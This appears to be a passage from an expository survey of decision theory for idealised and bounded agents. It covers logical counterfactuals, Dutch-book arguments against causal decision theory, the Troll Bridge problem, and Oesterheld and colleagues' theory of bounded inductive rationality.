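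Di Tillio and colleagues think imagined cases can be useful, and perhaps vital, for reasoners with limited powers. Working through one may bring to mind an overlooked hypothesis or show the reasoner that its weights were badly chosen. A reasoner may also fill in the missing outcome using extra assumptions, as statisticians do with missing data, and sometimes predict better as a result. But Di Tillio and colleagues warn that people may fill in historical counterfactuals to suit their existing political opinions.

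Jane's hypothetical case is useful because her formula can't otherwise take account of a closed road. Demski's practice games are useful to an agent that can't tell how a small game will end without running it. A logically omniscient agent would already know the ending and learn nothing from the game. An agent that only imagines the ending, using what it already believes, also learns nothing new about the world. If it then enters ten such imagined games into a similarity-weighted sum, they count as ten cases, and the agent favors an action more strongly without any new evidence.

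## 2020 to 2026: what to believe about actions never taken

Since 2020, researchers have studied whether an agent needs beliefs about untried actions in order to choose well and, if so, what it has to believe.

### Two ways to avoid impossible worlds

In 2020 Jessica Taylor proposed two alternatives to logical counterfactuals. Her example is a robot that learns its source code is A, takes action X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken action Y.

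Under Taylor's first alternative, there is no fact about what would have happened. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know what its code will output, so as far as it knows, it could take either action. It can reason with material implications such as "if I take Y, I get 10" and choose the action with the better result. Once it knows that it takes X, every implication that starts with "if I take Y" is vacuously true. An observer who already knows the output therefore can't use these implications to judge whether the robot chose well, which Taylor considered the approach's main weakness.

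In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this agent believes that the million is in the box if and only if it will take just that box. Taking one box therefore yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one. Counterfactual mugging makes it inconsistent over time. Suppose the predictor asks for $10 on heads and the reward on tails is $1,000,000. Before the toss, the agent values paying at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10 = $499,995, so it would decide to pay. After it sees heads, the only relevant implication is that paying costs $10, and it refuses. The agent is also vulnerable to spurious proofs about its own action, so it needs something like the chicken rule.

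The second alternative lets the source code depend on the whole policy. If the robot's policy were to take Y on learning that its code is A, its code would not be A, and it would never have learned this. Its programmers would have written some other program, B. This is consistent, but it requires a different past. A Newcomb predictor who studied the code would have studied B, so an agent that reasons this way takes one box. It also pays in counterfactual mugging, because it compares policies instead of single actions. It doesn't need the chicken rule, since a proof that A outputs X implies nothing about a world in which the robot runs B.

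However, Taylor wanted this agent to ignore its observations when it chooses a policy, but still use the logical facts it has worked out. If a digit of π replaced the coin flip, the agent would presumably plan to pay and then refuse once it had computed the digit. So it avoids the first agent's inconsistency only when the coin is physical.

Demski worried instead that an agent may keep choosing an action that has always given a lower reward. Suppose an agent has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always given a reward of 10 and right a reward of 5. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this evidence. The most likely world with such a program may be very unlike the real one, and going right might give a reward of 100 there. Demski considers programs that go left except when they have gone right less than one time in N.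 If a tenth of the worlds with such programs have unusually high rewards, the agent can expect to find one of these worlds by about N = 10. It is then tempted to go right whenever it has done so less than a tenth of the time, as the program in that world would, so it may never learn to go left more than 90% of the time.

Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect optimiser going right when left is obviously better. She thought it more reasonable to conclude that an agent that goes right isn't a perfect optimiser. She granted that her theory was not well worked out, but thought it had better prospects than one that has to make sense of a contradiction. Even if she is right, this doesn't answer Demski, because a world can be consistent and still have no bearing on the choice.

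### Making money from the difference

Demski's own approach treats counterfactual beliefs as subjective, like probabilities. The axioms of probability require an agent's beliefs to be consistent with each other, but they don't determine how likely rain is. The weakest comparable rule for counterfactuals is that if an agent believes B would lead to A, and B happens, then A must happen too. This rule lets an agent believe almost anything about actions it doesn't take, including beliefs that lead it to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

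In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that rational agents must meet a stricter condition: the payoff an agent expects from supposing that it takes an action must equal the payoff it expects conditional on taking it. Write these as E[U | do(a)] and E[U | a], where "do" can stand for any kind of counterfactual, physical or logical. If the two differ by an amount D, a bookie can make money from the agent as follows:

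1. Just before the decision, the bookie sells the agent a bet at a price of 2d. The bet counts only if the agent takes action a. It then pays U − E[U | do(a)] if the conditional expectation is the higher of the two, and E[U | do(a)] − U if it is the lower. (If the result is negative, the agent pays the bookie.)
2. The agent values the bet using its ordinary probabilities, which make it worth P(a) × D. If 2d is less than this, it buys.
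3. As part of the decision itself, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for d. The agent now compares its options using counterfactual expectations. If it takes a, it expects U to be E[U | do(a)], so the bet is worth nothing. If it takes another action, the bet doesn't count and is again worth nothing. Either way, it prefers to sell.
4. The agent has paid 2d and received d, so it has lost d whatever it does.

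Suppose a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor thinks there is a 10% chance that it will take one box. It therefore gives the opaque box a 10% chance of being full. Its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is $100,000, while its conditional expectation is $1,000,000. Before the decision, the bet is worth 0.1 × $900,000 = $90,000 to the agent, so it buys the bet for $2. While deciding, it sells the bet back for $1.

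The bookie doesn't need to know what the agent will do, or anything else that the agent doesn't know. The two expectations differ here only because the predictor knows more about the choice than the agent does. If the predictor knew no more than the agent, the agent would learn nothing new about the box from its own choice. The expectations would then agree, and CDT and EDT would each recommend taking both boxes.

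An agent that thinks ahead might refuse to buy in step 1, since it can foresee selling at a loss. Demski's earlier *Dutch-Booking CDT* avoids this by having the bookie make the second offer whether or not the agent accepts the first. It uses Death in Damascus, with a CDT agent that is equally likely to stay or flee. As it chooses a city, the agent can also buy a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives. Its counterfactual expectations give it an even chance of surviving, so it values the bet at 0.5 more than the price and buys it. Immediately afterwards, the bookie offers the agent 0.5 in return for 3 if it survives. The agent has now made its choice and is sure that Death predicted that choice, so it accepts and ends up 0.5 poorer.

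In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a single decision in which a CDT agent loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At most one box is empty, so the agent must think at least one of them has a 50% or greater chance of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to the agent, so the agent buys it. But the box an agent buys contains the money only 25% of the time, so the agent loses an average of $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

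### What the bets assume

Demski's argument requires P(a) to be greater than zero, because an agent that is certain it won't take an action will pay nothing for a bet on it. If P(a) is small, the bookie can win only a small amount, so an agent can hold odd beliefs about unlikely actions without losing much.

It also matters where the probability comes from. One commenter on the later version of the argument considered an agent that is forced to try every action occasionally and decides what to do only the rest of the time. When this agent acts as it decided, it sells a bet that was void anyway. When it explores, it may still hold the bet, which then pays, so its loss isn't certain. Demski answered that CDT is supposed to give good advice to any agent, including one that explores, and it advises selling the bet back in every case.

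The argument also assumes that buying a bet doesn't change how likely the agent is to take each action. Dutch book arguments usually make a similar assumption, and Demski suggests keeping the stakes small enough not to matter. But the assumption is harder to justify when the bets are about the agent's own choice. In one counterexample to the earlier version of the argument, a bet on surviving the right-hand path made that path the better choice, so going right was no longer a sign that a cosmic ray had hit the agent.

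Because of the Troll Bridge problem, Demski did not conclude that an agent should drop counterfactuals and use conditional expectations, as EDT does, even though that is the obvious conclusion from these assumptions.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* is Demski's account of a result by Sam Eisenstat, who worked with him on these questions. It generalises the bridge problem that defeats policy selection: the troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for any stupid reason, not just because it is exploring. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading through a stream instead is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. (The example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* is the same problem without the story, and with slightly different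 payoffs.) The agent looks for proofs of what each action leads to and takes the one with the highest proven payoff. PA can reason about it as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent would cross only if it had also proved that crossing leads to a higher payoff.
3. It does cross, so PA has proved two different payoffs for the same action and is inconsistent.
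4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

The agent wades through the stream. Demski doesn't object to this, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But the agent is also certain that the bridge would have blown up, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, and that certainty seems wrong.

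One commenter found it sane for an agent to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski compared this to chess. To judge whether a move is bad, a player has to work out what follows from it without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise she might avoid a good move just because it looks mad, even if it looks mad only because she avoids it.

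The second version is harder to defend. The agent now assigns probabilities, giving probability 1 to whatever it can prove, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, it will expect crossing to be worse than the stream, so it can cross only because of the rule, and the troll will blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing leads to −10.

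The same argument applies if the explosion lowers utility by only 0.000001. Crossing would then be worthwhile even with one chance in a million of getting across, so such an agent isn't weighing a small risk against a large reward. Because the agent never triggers the chicken rule, it could have crossed safely.

Exploration doesn't help if the troll punishes it too, for the same reason that policy selection fails at the bridge. An agent that uses a logical inductor might cross safely for years, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the argument and never deliberately crosses again.

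An ordinary reinforcement learner, which doesn't reason about proofs, has a milder problem. It may never learn to cross if it starts out pessimistic, but it keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic. Demski considers this a problem with the learner's starting beliefs, whereas an agent that respects proofs refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs. Such an agent needs the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs about the $5 and the $10, but here the rule leads it to the wrong choice.

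### Equal in practice, different in hypotheticals

Demski proposes making the two kinds of expectation agree in every situation that really arises, without computing one from the other. Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so no bookie can profit from a difference between them. If there were a proof that crossing leads to −10, the conditional expectation would have to fall to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked good. The troll doesn't object to crossing for that reason, so the bridge would hold and the agent would get 10. Since a proof that crossing leads to −10 would no longer make that outcome true, Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the conditional expectation never has to fall.

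A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish anyone who doesn't decide as EDT does, and since EDT doesn't cross, nobody could get across.

This shows that such beliefs are possible but not how an agent would come to have them. Demski illustrates the difficulty with a repeated Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the large one. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. A market contains traders with two hypotheses about what each choice would earn:

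| | Physical hypothesis | Logical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 10p | 10 |
| Two boxes | 1 + 10p | 1 |

Suppose p is 1/2, and the agent takes one box and gets $10. The logical hypothesis predicted this exactly, while the physical one predicted $5. But on the physical view, the $10 only shows that the box was full, so taking both would have paid $11. If traders with most of the market's money hold that view, the price for two-boxing moves to 11. Traders who bet on a price of 1 lose their money, and they probably can't win it back, because nobody ever sees what two-boxing would have paid that day.

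If bets on two-boxing were void whenever the agent took one box, the traders with the logical hypothesis would not lose money this way. But the prices of ordinary conditional bets have to change when someone proves an implication, which brings back the problem with the troll. Demski wants a new sort of conditional bet that is void when its condition is false but whose price doesn't have to change in response to such proofs. He didn't know how to construct one when he wrote the post, although he considered the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled" apart from such mathematics. He also said that none of these proposals would solve counterfactual mugging.

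His later essay *Coherent Care* makes it harder to rely on conditional expectations. It calls a decision problem calibrated for an agent if the beliefs the problem gives the agent match what happens. The smoking lesion problem isn't calibrated for CDT. If CDT agents always smoke and know it, they can't believe that their smoking is a sign of the lesion. Demski thinks it unfair to give an agent false beliefs and then blame it for choosing badly. But if the beliefs are accurate, an action that the agent will not take has probability zero, so EDT can't evaluate it and the bookie has no bet to sell. Demski sees several possible repairs but doesn't commit to one. He would give up calibration only if a realistic guarantee about what the agent learns replaced it.

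### Promises that the agent has to test

The theory of bounded inductive rationality, in which Oesterheld and colleagues have hypotheses compete by promising rewards, offers a guarantee about learning and needs no beliefs about untaken actions. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It rejects a hypothesis whenever the promised reward is higher than its own estimate. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

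- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also have tested the hypothesis by taking the option it recommended. Over these tests, the running total of reward minus promise must fall without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a sure amount or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The sure amount alternates between 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent can't predict the digits any better than coin tosses. The hypothesis "take the sure amount, and expect exactly that" is always accurate, so its total stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The hypothesis "bet on the digit, and expect 0.49" gains 0.01 per test on average, so the agent can reject it only finitely often too. The same is true with any expected payoff below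 0.5 in place of 0.49.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.6 in half the rounds and 0.5 in the others, for an average of 0.55. The first condition requires its rewards to keep up with these estimates. To average 0.55, the agent must take the 0.6 when it is offered and otherwise bet on the digit, because always taking the sure amount or always betting averages 0.5.

The promises matter because an agent that only compared how well different rules had done could go wrong if it tried them in different circumstances. For example, suppose every option is a number and the agent receives the number it picks. If it tries "take the largest" mostly when all the numbers are small, and a worse rule mostly when some are large, the worse rule may have the better record. To correct for this, the agent would have to know which rounds were alike in the relevant respects, which is the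 reference class problem again. But the promise in "take the largest number, and expect to get it" holds in every round, so the agent can't go on rejecting that rule, however unevenly it tests the rules.

### What such an agent can achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their auction among hypotheses produces an agent of this kind, which needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do. No such agent can have the same time limit as its hypotheses, because one of them could then compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never take the recommended action, so it would never test the promise.

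They also prove that if some easily identified option guarantees a reward in each round, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those guarantees. The same holds for options that pay off at random with a computable average, or that look random to an agent with limited computing power. An agent that can always walk away without loss therefore can't keep losing money on average to a bookie, although it may lose some while learning.

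The first of these results concerns a problem that a perfectly informed agent can't solve. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it chooses the second. An agent that knew it would choose the first would see that the second was worth more and switch, so it can't both know what it will choose and choose what is best. The bounded agent takes the first option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, because following the recommendation "take the first, and expect 1/2" always yields 1/2.

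When two of these agents play a game against each other, each eventually averages at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. Almost any outcome that gives both of them more than that is possible, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent tries only to maximise its reward in the present round, so these outcomes don't depend on threats about later ones. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, the theory doesn't predict which outcome will occur.

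### The tests still take place in the world

The agent must test some hypotheses infinitely often, but the tests can become very rare because the allowances in the auction shrink over time. In one schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues give, the i-th hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. In the problem with the sure 1/2, suppose the first hypothesis always recommends the other option and promises 1, but earns nothing each time the agent follows it. To win the auction, it has to outbid an accurate rival that offers 1/2, so it loses at least 1/2 with each failure. Its allowance over the first million rounds totals about 14.4, enough for fewer than 30 failures. Over the first trillion rounds, it is enough for fewer than 60.

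Testing a recommended action does little harm if the agent loses only half a unit of reward each time, but if the action is to press a button that destroys the world, even one test is too many. Forced random exploration has the same drawback. The theory makes no exception for actions that look dangerous, because the agent has to try any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects to get. Demski prefers an agent that experiments only when it thinks the information is worth the risk, but he accepts that such an agent may never correct a mistaken belief that an action is a trap.

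Games that an agent merely computes can't replace these tests, because the second condition counts only rounds in which the agent actually took the recommended option. A hypothesis can still use computed games to determine what to recommend and how much to promise. If this makes its promises accurate, the agent can follow it from the start, but the agent will still test a hypothesis that makes larger, unfounded promises.
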